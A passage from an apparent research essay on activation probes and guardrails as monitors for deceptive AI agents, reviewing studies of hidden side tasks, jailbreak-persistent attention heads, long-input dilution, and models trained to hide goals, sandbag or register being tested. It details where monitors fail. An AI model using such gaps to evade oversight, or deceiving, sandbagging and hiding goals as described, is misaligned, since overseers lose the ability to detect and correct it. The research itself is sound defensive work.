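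The researchers also control which token the probe reads. After each agent action, the monitor inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". It fills in the answer "No", then "Yes", and compares the probe's scores for the two answers. The probe therefore reads similar tokens in use and in training, which avoids the transfer problem that may have distorted the refusal cliff. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an earlier probe built from "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". It almost perfectly identified the prompts that triggered a planted behaviour, but Anthropic left open whether such a probe would detect deception that nobody had planted.

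Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had hidden instructions to pursue a side task. On two sets of tasks, the best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did. On the second set, though, the probes needed a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because vaguer ones caused false alarms in long sessions. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect might not ask the right question.

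Earlier studies that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite suggest that a model may represent different kinds of deception differently, or along several directions at once. Suppose lies about facts move the activations one unit along a direction $d_1$, and concealed actions move them one unit along a perpendicular direction $d_2$. A linear probe that reads only $d_1$ gives a concealed action the same score as honest behaviour. A linear probe trained on both kinds can read the direction halfway between them, but each kind then moves its score by only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. With $k$ perpendicular directions, each kind moves the score by $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.19 for 28 kinds. A nonlinear probe can respond fully to each direction.

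The simple probes did better in practice than this example suggests. On most of the larger models, the AUCs of all four probe designs were within 0.05 of one another, so different kinds of deception probably share much of their signal in those models, as different kinds of refusal do. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes, which read one token, reached 0.89, nonlinear probes that read one token reached 0.94, and the two designs that read across tokens and layers reached 0.98. This fits a signal with several directions or positions, but the probes differ in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

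### Heads that keep responding

Residual-stream probes give little information about which components supply the signal. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) looked for those components in guardrails, separate language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They placed unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of unsafe passages detected across 15 guardrails fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage instead, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length itself.

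In six guardrails, they measured attention from the last input token, where the guardrail produces its verdict. The share that went to the unsafe passage was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The guardrails thus have the same weakness as a probe with learned attention. For each head, Chen and colleagues then compared the attention per token inside and outside the passage:

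$$\sigma = \frac{\text{attention to the passage} \,/\, \text{tokens in the passage}}{\text{attention to the surrounding text} \,/\, \text{tokens in the surrounding text}}$$

A few heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, ranked high on this ratio at every length. The selection method partly explains this consistency, because the researchers chose the 5% of heads with the best average rank across lengths. Two other findings support the result. Heads ranked similarly in the base models from which the guardrails were trained (correlations of at least 0.74), so safety training seems to have strengthened heads that already singled out unsafe passages. Multiplying the selected heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight also raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same to random heads did not help.

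That gain is small compared with a loss of about 50 points. These heads apparently do the same job at every length, as the third premise requires, but the guardrails still fail because the heads' contribution no longer outweighs everything else. Cutting the text into chunks and checking each one separately raised average performance by 22%, compared with 13% for sharpening the heads' attention.

Adversarial prompts are a harder test of stability because their writers are trying to prevent a refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared how two Llama chat models responded to plain harmful requests and to disguised versions that got past the models' refusals. Some heads in the early layers contributed to the refusal signal on the plain requests but not on the disguised ones. Some heads in the middle layers kept signalling harm on the disguised requests,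 sometimes more strongly than on the plain ones. Removing these middle-layer heads substantially weakened the harm signal in those layers.

An attribution study on plain requests could rank both groups as safety heads. A monitor that read only the early heads would then work well in testing but fail under attack. The detector in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reads a broad set of components, and it was competitive with dedicated safety models on most benchmarks without any training. But Yin, Han and Li identified the persistent heads by their response to a few hundred successful attacks, and measured them only at the end of the request. A new kind of attack might suppress these heads too.

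Reading a single unit is usually weaker. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Behaviour that produces no readable signal

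Degeneracy affects monitors differently from how it affects removals. If two mechanisms can produce the same lie but only one produces the signal that a probe reads, the probe misses every lie from the other. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 lies, all from the first mechanism, and the probe catches every one. An engineer can then be about 95% confident that the probe misses fewer than 0.3% of that mechanism's lies. But if a fifth of the lies in actual use come from the second mechanism, the probe will miss that fifth, and more tests on the same kind of data would not reveal the problem.

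In an experiment close to this situation, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, the model behaved like the original. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and flagged 2% of honest ones. When the model denied the same goal to free-tier customers, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false alarm rate.

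The model had the same weights in both cases and could produce the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal, in which case the denial isn't a lie and the probe is right not to flag it. But the probe would still not reveal the goal to an auditor who tested the model only as a free user. In another of their models, trained to underperform at mathematics, the AUC for false denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The signal a probe needs may therefore be absent until something in the context produces it.

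Developers can train on more than one kind of lie, and more varied data has helped wherever researchers have tried it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving at about 153,000 transcripts, and Alfano and colleagues' at about a million chunks. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of long attacks before long inputs were added to its training data, and 1% afterwards. More varied data is a strong remedy for gaps that someone has noticed, but a weaker one for gaps that nobody has noticed, because researchers can collect examples only of behaviour they can recognize or provoke.

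Reading several layers and positions also helps, but how much depends on whether the probes miss the same attacks. If two probes each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% of attacks escape both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when the misses are the same. Two probes trained on the same examples are likely to miss many of the same attacks, even if they read different layers. Their false alarms can also add up, because an alarm from either probe counts.

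A monitor that reads text is likely to have different blind spots. Whatever mechanism leads an agent to delete a database, the command appears in the text. However, the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another, as with the denials of hidden goals, and then a monitor can distinguish them only by reading activations. Text monitors may also become less useful as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as a reason Anthropic considers activation monitoring increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

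Anthropic's interpretability team is also working on tools that don't need labelled examples of each behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. A conventional probe would have found this only if someone had thought to train it to. The training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed, but does not directly require them to be faithful.

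In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment. Monitors that read activations still need to be improved, evaluated and deployed.
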